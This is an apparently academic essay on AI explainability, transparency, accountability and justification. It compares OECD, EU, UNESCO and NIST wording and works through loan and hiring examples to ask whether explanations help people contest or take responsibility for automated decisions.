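*Flexible and Context-Specific AI Explainability* (Beaudouin, Bloch and colleagues, 2020) arranges the terms by how they contribute to one another. Explainability is part of transparency. Transparency contributes to traceability, because people need information about a decision to trace it back to its origins. Traceability contributes to auditability, because auditors have to find the information they evaluate. All of these contribute to accountability, the overall goal.

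The order is useful for planning, since a lender that wants to pass an audit next year can work backwards and see that it has to start keeping logs now. But the steps depend on each other less than the image of a chain suggests. A log that shows who typed €10,000 makes the error traceable even if nobody can explain the model. Beaudouin and colleagues also note that transparency may consist of raw information that needs further work before people can understand it, which is hard to reconcile with treating explainability as part of transparency.

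Beaudouin and colleagues acknowledge that there is no agreement on how to use the terms. Other authors make transparency a part of explainability, and some practitioners use "interpretability" for understanding a whole system and "explainability" for understanding one decision. Beaudouin and colleagues treat those two words as synonyms, partly because dictionaries do. They also equate local explanations with post hoc ones. XAI researchers usually distinguish the two, since a simple model that imitates a network across all inputs is post hoc but global.

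Beaudouin and colleagues also make a more practical proposal, which is to choose an explanation by its context. The lender, for example, would first establish who needs the explanation, how much harm the system could do and what the law requires, then see which technical tools are available, and then decide what to provide. They illustrate the first step with a semi-autonomous car that does not slow down for a cyclist. The driver needs to know at once that the car has not recognised the cyclist, while an investigator needs a detailed record of every stage of the decision. They also identify seven kinds of cost in providing explanations, and argue that an explanation is worth providing only if its benefits to society are greater than its costs. The lender bears most of those costs and the applicant gets much of the benefit, so it matters a good deal who weighs one against the other.

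### A list

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a voluntary framework for managing the risks of AI. The framework's chapter *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023) lists seven characteristics of trustworthy systems, including "accountable and transparent" and "explainable and interpretable". It calls transparency, explainability and interpretability "distinct characteristics that support each other". Transparency can show what happened in the system, explainability can show how it made a decision, and interpretability can show why it made that decision and what the decision means to the user.

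For the refused applicant, the answers might look like this:

- **What happened?** The system received an income of €40,000, three years in the job and a debt of €10,000, calculated a score of 28 and refused.
- **How?** It multiplied each figure by a weight, added the results and compared the total with 30.
- **Why?** A score of 28 means that the lender thinks the risk of not being repaid is too high, mainly because of a modest income and a short time in the job.

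The questions are easy to use, and the first would lead the applicant to the figure that is wrong. The labels are more confusing, because in XAI "interpretability" usually means that a person can follow the model's workings directly. NIST uses "explainability" for a representation of those workings and "interpretability" for the meaning of an output. To improve interpretability, it suggests describing why the system made a particular prediction, which XAI researchers would call a local explanation. If a manager who only wanted better refusal letters asked an engineer to make the lender's network "interpretable", the engineer might spend months replacing it with a formula.

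Some items on the list also depend on others. NIST writes that "accountability presupposes transparency", which is a stronger claim than that of Beaudouin and colleagues, who say only that transparency contributes to accountability.

### Four influential texts

Governments and companies often take their wording from four nonbinding texts: the *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (2019, last revised in 2024), the 2019 ethics guidelines by the European Commission's expert group on AI, UNESCO's 2021 recommendation, and NIST's 2023 framework. NIST says it is still revising its framework, so the 2023 wording is the one to compare for now.

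| Text | Terms | Who or what has the property | Who must be told |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD | Transparency and explainability; accountability, including traceability | The organisations and individuals behind a system, who must disclose information and ensure that it works properly | People who interact with the system, people it affects, and those "adversely affected", who must be able to challenge its output |
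| EU expert group | Explicability as a principle; transparency (traceability, explainability, communication) and accountability (including auditability and redress) as requirements | Processes, which must be transparent, and decisions, which must be explainable | "Those directly and indirectly affected", in terms suited to their expertise |
| UNESCO | Transparency and explainability; responsibility and accountability | Systems are explainable, and the people and organisations behind them are responsible | People subject to a decision, who should be able to "access the reasons" for it |
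| NIST | Accountable and transparent; explainable and interpretable | The AI system | Operators, overseers, users and "individuals interacting with such a system" |

The OECD and UNESCO pair transparency with explainability, whereas NIST pairs it with accountability. The EU group counts traceability as part of transparency, but in 2024 the OECD moved it to accountability. If a lender logs who entered an applicant's debt figure, it is improving its transparency under the EU group's guidelines and its accountability under the OECD's. This difference can cause confusion when people use the terms with different texts in mind.

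Differences over who or what is accountable matter more. NIST lists "accountable" among the characteristics of a system, which is the kind of phrasing Cooper and colleagues object to, but adds that people seeking accountability should consider the roles of those involved. NIST is also the vaguest of the four about the decision subject. An applicant who fills in an online form clearly interacts with the system. It is less clear that an applicant who hands a paper form to a clerk does, though both receive the same refusal.

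The OECD says those responsible should give people plain information about the data, factors and logic behind a decision, but only "where feasible and useful". This qualification does not apply to the next item on its list, information that lets people adversely affected by an output challenge it, though the whole list is subject to context and the state of the art. A lender using an opaque network could therefore argue that it cannot describe the network's logic, but would have more trouble justifying a refusal to disclose the figures it used and the address for complaints.

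The EU group goes further and acknowledges that it is not always possible to explain why a model produced an output. In such cases, it says, other "explicability measures" may be required, such as traceability, auditability and clear communication about what the system can do. Explicability here clearly means more than explaining the model, because these measures can be applied even when nobody can explain it.

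### Accountability in the OECD's sense

The OECD is unusual in explaining how accountability differs from responsibility and liability. According to its *Accountability (Principle 1.5)*, accountability implies an ethical or other expectation that guides people's conduct and allows them to explain the reasons for their decisions. If something goes wrong, it also implies acting to ensure a better outcome in future. Liability refers to adverse legal consequences. Responsibility can also involve moral expectations, but it can refer simply to a causal link between someone and an outcome.

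The distinction is helpful but limited. On this account, the lender is accountable if it can give its reasons and fixes the way it checks files. The OECD expects organisations to show that their systems work properly, for example by documenting key decisions or allowing audits "where justified". But it does not say who may question them or what happens if the answers are poor, so it leaves out the forum in Bovens's definition. The OECD's use of the term is closer to accountability as a virtue than as a mechanism.

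The OECD does not use its own terms consistently. On a page introducing its Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI (2026), it calls the same principle "responsibility" and then explains that those who deploy AI must be accountable. The OECD describes the guidance as the first of its kind that governments have agreed on internationally, backed by all OECD members, 17 partner governments and the EU.

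The guidance is meant to help companies manage the risks of AI in practice, which gives the principle some of the procedure it lacked. An earlier report, the OECD's *Advancing accountability in AI*, describes such a procedure. An organisation defines the scope and the people concerned, assesses the risks, treats them, and governs the process by monitoring, documenting and consulting. At the lender, this could mean estimating how many files contain wrong debts, adding a second check, and reporting the error rate every year. The applicant would benefit if the check caught the mistake, but if it didn't, risk management alone would not provide anyone to complain to, and the lender could accept one wrong refusal as part of a low error rate.

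### Reasons to contest and properties of explanations

Three of the four texts connect explanation with the chance to object. The EU group warns that "a decision cannot be duly contested" without information about how the system reached it. The OECD wants people to be able to challenge outputs, and UNESCO wants them to be able to ask a staff member to review and correct a decision. XAI researchers, by contrast, mostly test whether an explanation matches the model.

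The two standards can give opposite results. Suppose the lender sends this letter: "Compared with the average applicant, you lost 4 points for income, 4 for time in your job and 2 for debt." These SHAP values are faithful to the formula. But the letter omits the €10,000 figure, so the applicant would notice the error only if they happened to know that the average debt is €8,000.

Now suppose the letter reads: "We recorded your debt as €10,000. If this is wrong, write to the manager named below, who can change the decision." The applicant could use this letter to correct the figure, bring the score up to 30 and get the loan, even though it is almost worthless as an explanation of the model. It would do badly on any test of faithfulness, since it doesn't mention the weights or even the other inputs.

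XAI and the guidelines do overlap. Counterfactuals can help people contest decisions, and SHAP can supply what the EU group calls the "combination of input factors" behind an output. A faithful explanation is sometimes necessary for a successful challenge, though it is never enough on its own. An applicant who suspects discrimination, for example, gains nothing from a letter that misstates which inputs affected the decision.

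The EU group also extends explainability to human decisions, such as an organisation's choice of where to use a system. No XAI method explains these decisions. If a manager at the lender raised the threshold from 27 to 30, the reason can come only from the manager or a record of the decision. A data scientist who takes "explainability" in the guidelines to mean LIME or SHAP will leave these decisions out without noticing.

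### Herzog's warning

The philosopher and engineer Christian Herzog warned about a related mistake in a 2022 comment, *On the Risk of Confusing Interpretability with Explicability*. Developers of black-box models can now use attractive and fairly standardised explanation tools, while developers of interpretable models, whose workings people can understand, have fewer tools for showing users those workings. A black box with a polished explanation may therefore look easier to understand than an interpretable model, and organisations may choose it for that reason. Herzog wants researchers to build better tools for making interpretable models explicable.

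The loan formula supports the first half of this, because it is about as interpretable as a model can be, yet some applicants could not read it without help. Another lender might use a neural network with an app that shows the message "with €2,500 more income you would have been approved". Most applicants would probably find the second lender clearer, but they might be wrong to trust it more, since they have learned only one fact about one case, while the first lender has disclosed its whole formula.

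The claim about tools is weaker for a model this simple. The first lender could build the same app in an afternoon, and its explanations would be easier to check. Herzog's concern applies better to more complicated transparent models. For example, a hospital might use a model whose equations represent how a drug spreads through the body. With the right help, a doctor could learn a lot from those equations. A tool that treats the model as a black box and returns a ranking of inputs would leave out the knowledge in the equations, which was the reason to choose the model.

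The surveys make the confusion worse. Jobin and colleagues count interpretability and explicability as the same principle, so their total for that principle includes both guidelines that call for simple models and guidelines that call for someone to answer for the results. Under Floridi and colleagues' definition, a model's properties alone could not make it explicable, because half of explicability is knowing who is responsible.

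### The case for a broad word

One reason to keep the broad term "explicability" alongside the narrower ones is that people who complain about a decision often can't tell what went wrong. Someone refused a loan does not know whether the problem is the formula, the data, the threshold or a clerk's carelessness, and so cannot know whether to ask for an explanation, a log or the name of the person responsible. Applicants who may demand only the items on a list have to guess which one they need, but if the lender owes them an explicable decision, it has to work out what went wrong and give them whatever they need to see it.

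A broad term also makes it harder for an organization to declare its work finished too early. A data science team can accurately explain every score and report that explainability is complete, even though nobody has been appointed to deal with objections. Under a principle that includes accountability, the work is clearly unfinished. The EU group's fallback has a similar effect, because a lender that cannot explain a network still has obligations.

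The same flexibility lets an organisation substitute the easier parts for the harder ones. The lender could publish a page about its network's capabilities and call this an explicability measure, without ever trying a simpler model or looking for the reasons behind its refusals. The EU group limits this danger by using explicability only as a heading and setting separate requirements for traceability, explainability, communication, auditability and redress. If a regulator asked only whether the system was explicable, the lender would say yes. The regulator would learn more by asking for the formula, the record of the applicant's case and the name of the manager who can reverse the decision.

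## Whether a person must understand an AI recommendation to be responsible for acting on it

A lender can name a manager who has the power to reverse refusals, but that manager may not know why the lender's neural network turned an applicant down. If the manager upholds a refusal that turns out to be discriminatory, it isn't clear that the manager deserves blame. Baum, Mantel and colleagues (2022), in *From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, argue that people in this position often cannot be responsible, in the sense of blameworthy, without an explanation of the system's recommendation.

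### Herbert and April

Herbert is a human resources manager. If he turned down April, a Black woman, because of her race and gender, he would plainly be to blame. Suppose instead that his company lets an AI system screen and rank the applicants, and that it puts April last because of a bias nobody knows about. April has suffered the same discrimination, but no person decided to reject her. Baum and colleagues would put Herbert back in charge of the decision and give him an explanation. Their argument has six steps:

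1. When a high-stakes decision wrongs someone, there should be a person who is a fair target of blame.
2. If a system decides alone, there is often no such person, because its developers and buyers could not foresee the particular wrong or did all they could to prevent it.
3. So a human should often make the final decision, and the system should only make a recommendation.
4. People are directly to blame for a decision only if they are in a position to know what they are doing, including what makes it wrong.
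5. Someone who acts on an unexplained recommendation is often not in that position.
6. So the human needs an explanation of the recommendation, ideally one that sets out the system's reasons.

They give two reasons for the first premise. People who can expect blame have an incentive to decide carefully. April also seems to have a claim to justice that the victim of a natural disaster lacks, since people built and used the system that harmed her.

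The fourth premise is the knowledge condition on responsibility. Someone who turns on a light and, through a freak fault, electrocutes a neighbour is responsible for turning on the light but not for the electrocution. Likewise, if Herbert follows an accredited system that he has good reason to trust, he knows that he is rejecting April but is not in a position to know that he is discriminating against her. An explanation that listed her race as a factor would put him in a position to know this. If it instead listed her college, hobbies and postcode, Baum and colleagues expect that Herbert would find these suspicious or irrelevant and at least check how the system rated similar candidates.

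### Why disagreement is the central case

In the fuller version of the story, Herbert reads the ten best applications himself and puts April in his top three. She has excellent grades from Yale, speaks a useful foreign language and has worked abroad. The system leaves her out of its top three. It may be biased, or it may have found that people with this combination of strengths soon leave for better jobs. Herbert's reasons for ranking her highly are good but not conclusive, and without an explanation he cannot tell which is true. Baum and colleagues conclude that his choice would be arbitrary whether he followed the system or his own judgment.

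They focus on disagreement because that is where a recommendation can improve a decision. If the system only confirms what Herbert already thinks, the company gains little from using both. If it contradicts him and he cannot find out why, he loses the knowledge he needs to be responsible for the decision.

They favour explanations in terms of reasons because people settle disagreements by comparing reasons. Herbert and the system may disagree about a fact, such as how much experience April has, or about how much a fact should count. Suppose April's mother bribed Yale to admit her. A counterfactual explanation might be that the system would have recommended April without the bribe. Herbert still wouldn't know whether the system counted the bribe against her or merely gave her no credit for the degree. A list of reasons, with their weights and their effects on one another, would show which.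 Whether a machine can have reasons is disputed. Schmidt, Baum and colleagues, in *The Reasons of AI Systems*, defend the idea that it can, on the ground that people use these systems because the systems work so well.

Baum and colleagues limit their conclusion in several ways. A self-driving car may have no time to hand a decision to a human, let alone explain it, and if such cars are clearly safer than human drivers, it may be right to accept that nobody is to blame for some crashes. They do not extend this exception to autonomous weapons. They think film recommendations matter too little to justify the effort of explaining them. They also accept that compensation might sometimes make up for the lack of anyone to blame, and that other arrangements may secure responsibility better in some settings.

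### Would compensation or an honest answer be enough?

Baum and colleagues worry that employers would be careless if only the developer were responsible. A legislature could address this worry without blaming Herbert, by making employers liable even when they are not at fault. His company would then have a reason to check its system.

The argument from justice is harder to answer. Compensation may cover April's lost salary without anyone acknowledging that she was wronged. Kiener's strict answerability would add that acknowledgement, since Herbert could owe April an answer for his part even if he could not have known about the bias. Baum and colleagues accept that this would help, but think a victim of discrimination should also be able to direct her resentment at someone.

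If Herbert, his company and the developers all took proper care, nobody deserves that resentment, and it is hard to see how April would be better off if one of them were to blame. The explanation is more valuable to her before the decision than after it, because if Herbert learns about the bias in time and overrules the system, she remains a candidate and there is nothing to blame him for.

### Are developers and buyers really out of reach?

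The second premise rests on three difficulties. First, so many people contribute to a system that it is hard to say who is at fault. Second, developers may be unable to foresee a particular biased output. Their data often leave out characteristics such as sexual orientation, and a system that looks fair to women overall may still be unfair to a small group of them. Third, even the least biased system anyone could build may make some biased decisions.

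Developers who cannot foresee April's rejection can still foresee that a hiring system will treat some people unfairly, so the second difficulty excuses them only if they took reasonable precautions. If the best possible system discriminates less than human managers do, letting Herbert overrule it so that there is someone to blame could lead to more discrimination against applicants.

Baum and colleagues' own argument makes it easier to hold the buyer responsible. Once a company knows that its managers cannot detect bias without explanations, it can foresee the danger of buying a system that provides none. Zhu, Lu and Ding (2026) argue more generally in *Understanding-First AI Engineering* that a lack of understanding does not necessarily remove responsibility when an organisation was obliged to obtain the knowledge. Whoever approved the purchase may therefore be to blame for buying carelessly.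 Baum and colleagues could reply that this is only indirect responsibility, and that April wants someone to answer for discriminating against her. But it seems fitting for her to be angry at an executive who ignored an obvious risk to people like her.

### Relying knowingly on an opaque tool

Herbert may also be responsible for choosing to rely on the system. In the disagreement case, he knows that such systems can have hidden biases, so he takes a risk by following its recommendation. Whether he deserves blame depends on how reasonable the risk was. Accreditation by a trustworthy body counts in his favour, while ignoring a series of complaints would count against him.

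He also has more than two options, since he could interview April or ask a colleague to read her application without seeing the ranking. A loan officer who thinks a refusal looks odd could compare the file with the applicant's paper form and discover the wrong debt figure. An officer who had time to check but didn't would be blameworthy, even without an explanation of the network. The fifth premise therefore overlooks that an explanation is only one way of getting into a position to know.

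These options require time and authority that an employer may not provide. The researcher Madeleine Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for cases where a person takes the blame for a system they had little control over. *Don't blame me* (2026) recommends giving overseers a meaningful choice and a real chance to prevent bad outcomes, and telling them clearly where their responsibility ends, so that they do not become scapegoats. An officer who must clear fifty files a day and justify every departure from the system's recommendation has little real choice, even if the job description allows them to disagree with it.

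### Could a known error rate replace the explanation?

Several philosophers think reliability matters more than explanation. Juan Durán and Karin Jongsma argue that doctors may trust an opaque system if it is the product of a reliable process, which for them includes sound methods and expert knowledge as well as test scores. Alex London points out that doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it worked. Buijsman (2023) replies in *Why and How Should We Explain AI?* that those doctors could still say why they chose the treatment, for instance because it had helped patients with similar symptoms.

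An error rate can make Herbert's choice less arbitrary. Suppose the system is right in 90% of cases and Herbert in 80%, there are only two possible verdicts, and their errors are independent. They disagree when exactly one of them is right, which is the system in 0.9 × 0.2 = 18% of cases and Herbert in 0.1 × 0.8 = 8%. When they disagree, the system is therefore right 18 times out of 26, or about 69% of the time, so Herbert has a good reason to follow it. Baum and colleagues concede that a track record can help in this way, but add that the two records may be equally good and that in hiring it is often hard to establish a record at all.

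But if Herbert always follows the system, he contributes nothing and will be wrong in about 31% of disagreements without knowing which ones. He also cannot tell from an overall error rate whether the errors fall mainly on Black women. Buijsman (2026), in *Accuracy is not all you need!*, argues that accuracy is therefore not enough for a person who must decide when to overrule the system. The quality of the final decisions depends on whether people follow the system when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong, which they are bad at doing.

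Buijsman cites experiments in which people used accuracy figures poorly. In one, participants agreed with a system 81% of the time when told it was 95% accurate, and 75% of the time when told it was 60% accurate. In another, people used a system that was 86% accurate to help spot fake hotel reviews. They kept their own answer in 72% of disagreements with the system and got 53.9% of reviews right, compared with 55.5% for people without it. In a 2022 study by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua, 181 professional recruiters assessed 44 job candidates. Recruiters whose system was 85% accurate made worse decisions than those whose system was 75% accurate, apparently because they put in less effort.

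These results show that an accurate system does not guarantee good decisions, but they do not show that explanations would help. Participants in the hotel study would have done far better by always following the system. Buijsman accepts that this outcome-based argument against an opaque system fails if the system leads to better results in practice.

Maya Krishnan suggests that to reconcile their judgement with a system's, people need to know only which features it used. Buijsman objects that two parties can consider the same features and still reach opposite conclusions. Herbert and the system may both have considered April's work abroad, but he could not tell from this which of them had judged it correctly.

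Robbins raises a different doubt, arguing that explanations help only people who already know which considerations are acceptable, and that those people could write the considerations into an ordinary program instead of using machine learning. Buijsman answers that people can often judge reasons they could not have written down as rules. For example, most passengers can tell when a driver has braked for a bad reason, even though few could write a program that drives.

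### Control without explanation

Meaningful human control, an approach developed by Filippo Santoni de Sio and others, starts from the control condition on responsibility rather than the knowledge condition. It requires that the system respond to human reasons (*tracking*) and that some suitably informed person can bear responsibility for the outcome (*tracing*). Baum and colleagues note that designers can try to meet both requirements without making individual outputs explainable.

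Herbert's company could test tracking by changing only the gender in thousands of old applications and checking that the rankings stay the same. For tracing, it could train a senior manager in the system's limits and give them the power to switch it off. The manager would need to know how the system behaves in general, whereas Herbert needs to know about this particular recommendation.

This suits fast systems, where nobody could read an explanation in time. It works less well for individual cases. A system that infers gender from hobbies could pass the test above, and if a thorough set of tests still missed the bias against April, the manager would have an excuse. Baum and colleagues are less optimistic than Santoni de Sio about securing responsibility for fully autonomous systems, but they think a human with explanations may be one way to achieve meaningful human control.

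### Do explanations help people catch wrong recommendations?

Herbert judges explanations mainly by whether they help people reject bad recommendations. An explanation that only makes people follow the system more often will still raise their scores if the system is usually right.

Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) measured the two effects separately in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*. They asked 240 people who had bought or evaluated used cars whether the asking prices in 16 advertisements were reasonable. An AI system gave advice based on photographs and technical specifications, and the researchers chose the advertisements so that this advice was right three times out of four. Some participants saw only the system's recommendation. Others also saw an explanation in ordinary language, separate verdicts based on the photographs and the specifications, or both.

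| What participants saw | Followed correct advice | Overruled wrong advice | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation only | 68% | 44% | 62% |
| With separate verdicts | 72% | 36% | 63% |
| With an explanation | 72% | 40% | 64% |
| With both | 77% | 35% | 67% |

Overall, explanations raised the rate at which people followed correct advice from 69.9% to 74.6% (odds ratio 1.26). They did not significantly change how often people overruled wrong advice, which was 40.0% without explanations and 37.7% with them (odds ratio 0.91, 95% interval 0.69 to 1.20). That interval is consistent with a modest benefit or a modest harm. Even the best group scored below the 75% that participants would have achieved by always following the system's advice.

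Other recent experiments found similar patterns. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), with about 320 participants, found that the type of explanation had a small effect on how often people followed a prediction (partial eta squared 0.03) and no significant effect on their accuracy. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), about 200 people judged whether to agree with an AI system's assessments of factual claims. They rated explanations as more helpful than no explanation, by about half a standard deviation, but these had no detectable effect on their confidence or trust. So the fact that people like an explanation is poor evidence that it helps them notice errors.

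The experiment closest to Herbert's case is about loans. In *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Goyal, Baumler and colleagues (2023) asked people to predict whether applicants would repay on time, with advice from a model that the researchers had deliberately biased. One version of the model penalised women directly, and another penalised graduates of women's colleges, a proxy for gender. The explanations showed how much each input had counted for or against the applicant.

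With explanations, people noticed the direct bias but not the bias through colleges. This contradicts Baum and colleagues' expectation that substitutes such as a college or postcode would arouse suspicion. In both versions, explanations made people more likely to go along with the model's biased predictions. Even people who recognised that the direct bias was unfair made less fair decisions.

Goyal and colleagues then told participants that the model was biased, and told some of them which colleges were associated with women. When the bias worked through colleges, people who were told both things recognised it better and became more favourable to the disadvantaged applicants. So did people who had only partial information but also received explanations. Baum and colleagues say that Herbert needs background knowledge about discriminatory models, but the experiment suggests that he needs fairly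 specific knowledge about the particular model he is using, which an explanation of a single recommendation would not usually contain.

### When explanations do help

The form of an explanation matters. *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026) tested citations that let people trace a chatbot's claims about data back to the analysis behind them. People with citations tended to judge incorrect claims as less accurate than did people who saw program code or no explanation. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) describes research in which longer explanations made people more confident in AI answers but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. It also reports that explanations showing people how the model's reasoning differs from their own can help them judge better when to delegate. Such explanations are close to what Baum and colleagues want for Herbert.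 Mishra and colleagues used explanations that supported the system's verdict, so their result counts more against one-sided explanations than against a balanced list of reasons.

Buijsman goes further and argues that many disappointing experiments did not test real explanations. Participants who saw the usual scores for each input were no better at predicting what the system would do next, so they probably did not understand it. This reading is fair where researchers measured understanding separately. Without such a measure, anyone could dismiss any bad result by saying the explanation wasn't good enough.

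Opportunities to learn may matter as much as the explanation. A 2024 meta-analysis by Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues found that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone, and that explanations didn't solve the problem. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-analysed its 74 studies and found that only ten had conditions in which participants learned the correct answer after each case. Where people had explanations but no such feedback, the team did 0.31 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone (95% interval −0.48 to −0.11). Where they had both, the team did 0.30 better, though the interval (−0.18 to 0.48) included zero. None of the studies varied feedback experimentally, so other differences between them could explain the result.

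Herbert would rarely get this kind of feedback. If he rejects April, he will never find out how well she would have done the job, just as a lender usually does not learn whether an applicant it refused would have repaid. Both could learn from the people they accept, but that would not reveal wrongful rejections.

### In a position to know

Baum and colleagues require only that Herbert be "in a position to know" what he is doing. If having the relevant information on his screen is enough, his company could make him blameworthy by adding a panel that shows how much weight the system gives April's college. But the loan experiment suggests that he might well miss the bias and follow the system more readily than before. He would technically satisfy the knowledge condition, and the explanation would mainly shift the blame onto him.

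A fairer requirement is that a reasonably careful person in Herbert's job would notice the problem with the information and time available. This keeps the fourth premise but changes the conclusion. Herbert needs whatever would enable such a person to notice the problem, which may be an explanation, a warning about a known bias, access to the original documents or a second reader. A company could test each kind of help by planting recommendations it knows are wrong among the real ones and counting how many its managers catch with and without it. If careful managers miss most of them, the company cannot reasonably blame Herbert for missing one.

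Buijsman proposes keeping the system further from the final decision, so that people can explain what they decided without explaining the system. He cites a health insurer that automatically pays claims with high enough scores and sends the rest to employees. They assess these claims without AI assistance, so they can give their own reasons for rejecting one. A lender could do the same, approving applicants automatically above a high threshold and having loan officers assess everyone else without seeing a score. The officers would still know that the system had not approved these applicants, which might prejudice their assessments. If the model were biased against women, more women would also have to wait for a human decision, and an officer who saw only individual files could not detect the bias.

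## The difference between explaining a decision and justifying it

An employee who assesses an insurance claim without seeing a score can say why they rejected it, but the reason may be bad. We can know why someone made a decision without knowing whether it was right. Explaining a decision is easy to confuse with justifying it because people use the word "reason" for both.

### Causes, motives and justifications

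Suppose a tired loan officer refuses an applicant late on a Friday, but would have read the file properly and approved the loan on Monday. Tiredness was a cause of the refusal, though the officer would never offer it as a reason. The officer's reason was that people who have recently changed jobs often fail to repay. Philosophers call this a *motivating reason*, the consideration that moved the person to act. A *normative reason* counts for or against an action whatever anyone was thinking, and the recent job change may or may not be a normative reason to refuse this applicant.

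A motivating reason can explain an action without justifying it. *Justifiability and AI* (Babic, Cohen and Savulescu, 2026) describes a man who gives blood because he suspects he has a disease and knows the transfusion service will test for it. His reason explains the donation but doesn't justify it, because his doctor could have tested him without putting anyone else at risk. An action can also be right even when the person's reason for it was poor. *A Misdirected Principle with a Catch* (Robbins, 2019) gives the example of a chess player who makes the best available move because it leaves the board looking balanced. A balanced-looking board doesn't make a move good, so nobody should take that player's advice about the next one.

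An explanation of the lender's decision can report its causes, which are the applicant's figures, the weights and the threshold. Suppose the mistake in the file is bigger than in the earlier version of the example, and the applicant actually owes €7,000. The correct score is 32 + 6 − 7 = 31, so the lender should have approved the loan, but the SHAP contributions are still as faithful to the score of 28 as before. With the right figure, debt would have added a point, since the applicant owes less than the average of €8,000. Tests of faithfulness would not detect the mistake, because they compare the explanation with the model, and the model received the wrong debt too.

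An explanation can pass these tests just as easily when the criteria are unfair. If the formula took five points off for being short, "you lost five points because of your height" would be a faithful explanation, but the decision would still be indefensible.

### What an explanation can prove about an error

*Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) asks whether common XAI methods can show that a particular decision was wrong. It judges decisions by the lender's own aims. By that standard, a loan refusal can be wrong in two ways. The first is that the applicant would have repaid, which nobody can observe at the time. The second is that the applicant's true figures make repayment likely enough to meet the lender's threshold, but the model misestimates that probability or the file contains the wrong figures.

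For this second kind of error, Freiesleben and colleagues assume, in the applicant's favor, that the applicant combines the explanation with a common-sense rule and that the rule is correct. They then prove what follows when the explanation and the rule conflict.

| Method | Common-sense rule | What a conflict proves |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual | Very similar applicants should get the same decision | A decision about someone similar is wrong |
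| LIME | More income should not reduce the chance of a loan | The model's estimated probability is off somewhere nearby |
| Anchors, which finds conditions that nearly always fix the model's decision nearby | Certain facts are enough to justify approval | A decision about someone similar is wrong |

The results for LIME and Anchors need further conditions. For example, LIME's simple formula has to fit the model closely enough.

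The counterfactual explanation shows that the lender refuses the applicant at an income of €40,000 but would approve the same person at €42,500. If two people that similar should get the same decision, the lender is wrong about one of them, but the mistake could be approving the person with €42,500 rather than refusing the applicant. The applicant learns even less from LIME, because correcting the model's probabilities might not move anyone across the approval threshold. Most models make errors somewhere, so showing that this one does is not enough to overturn the refusal. The theorems do not cover SHAP, although Freiesleben and colleagues believe that extending the analysis to other methods would not change their main conclusion.

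They propose three kinds of evidence that could overturn a decision. The simplest is evidence that an input was wrong. If the applicant can prove that the debt is €7,000 and the formula then gives 31, the lender can maintain the refusal only by doubting its own model. To make this case, the applicant needs to see the file and try other values in the model, but doesn't need an explanation of how the model works.

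Another is disagreement among equally good models. Developers make some arbitrary choices in training, such as the random starting point, and these can change the result for an individual. Suppose the lender trains 100 networks by the same procedure, and 65 refuse the applicant while 35 approve. If the applicant's figures warrant approval, 65 networks are wrong, and if they warrant refusal, 35 are. Either way, a network picked at random has at least a 35% chance of being wrong about this person. This minimum would be zero if all 100 networks agreed, even if they had all learned the same mistake from the same data. The calculation also assumes that the lender has no good reason to prefer the network it chose. A 65–35 split seems a good reason for somebody to look at the file again, but a weaker reason to grant the loan, since most of the networks would still refuse.

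The applicant can also bring in facts that were not among the model's inputs, such as a signed contract for a better-paid job. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that if predictions make the best possible use of the available evidence, adding evidence never increases the expected number of wrong decisions. In practice the lender has no model that uses employment contracts as input, so the applicant has to argue the point with a person.

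All this concerns decisions that are wrong by the lender's own standards. When someone objects to the standards themselves, a single explanation can be enough to demand a review. In *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, Huang and Grote (2026) give the example "if you had been white, you would have been offered an interview". They argue that a rejected candidate may rely on this explanation even if a smaller change, such as another year of experience, would also have led to an interview.

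The right counterfactual is hard to obtain. Changing only a candidate's race or only her gender might make no difference while changing both does, so someone has to test the combinations. Ten yes-or-no characteristics can be changed in 1,023 different combinations. The employer also has little incentive to supply a counterfactual that proves discrimination. Huang and Grote propose letting decision subjects submit a limited number of their own queries to the model, with help from a case worker.

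Huang and Grote are less hopeful that counterfactuals will reveal factual mistakes. In their example, a bank refuses a woman a mortgage after recording the wrong debt-to-income ratio. A counterfactual about the ratio would show her the error, but the bank might give her a counterfactual about something else. Similarly, the refused loan applicant could not tell from "with €42,500 you would have been approved" that the recorded debt is wrong. Huang and Grote propose showing people their records and asking them to confirm that the records are correct.

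### The argument for justifiability

If explanations establish so little about whether a decision was right, perhaps people should ask for something else. Babic and colleagues argue that what matters to the people affected is a right to a justification. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. An explanation of a decision should supply the motivating reason behind it.
2. Post hoc methods such as LIME and SHAP promise this but cannot deliver it, because they fit a simpler account to the result afterwards.
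3. A justification needs only normative reasons, and people can assess those without knowing what produced the decision.
4. Trust does not require understanding. Doctors still don't fully know how paracetamol works, but people trust it because of the trials and institutions behind it.
5. So people can trust a model that is reliable and justifiable even if nobody can explain it.

They support the third step with a comparison to courts. An appeal judge checks whether the reasons in the trial judge's written opinion are sound. The appeal judge doesn't try to discover what really drove the trial judge, who may be sympathetic to the police after years as a prosecutor.

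In their main case, a system ranks a patient called Tom 57th out of 100 in a queue for kidneys, and Tom demands to know why. Babic and colleagues would answer by considering how badly he needs a kidney, how likely the transplant is to succeed and how many good years it would give him compared with other patients. They would add any moral limits on the decision, such as a rule that race must never count. In an extreme version of the case, the system puts all 50 White patients first, although they are in their fifties and in poor health, while the 50 Black patients, including Tom, are in good health and in their twenties or just thirty. It is hard to see how anyone could justify Tom's place.

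A justification can appeal to the procedure, to the pattern of outcomes or to both. Someone might defend even Tom's queue if coin tosses had determined it. Babic and colleagues think that a lottery could be acceptable for scarce vaccines in an emergency, but normally not for organs. They want people to do the moral reasoning themselves, because facts about what most people prefer do not settle what is right. They consider justifications most important when a decision distributes something scarce or has severe consequences. For less serious decisions, people might have to apply for a justification.

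### Can anyone check a justification without knowing the criteria?

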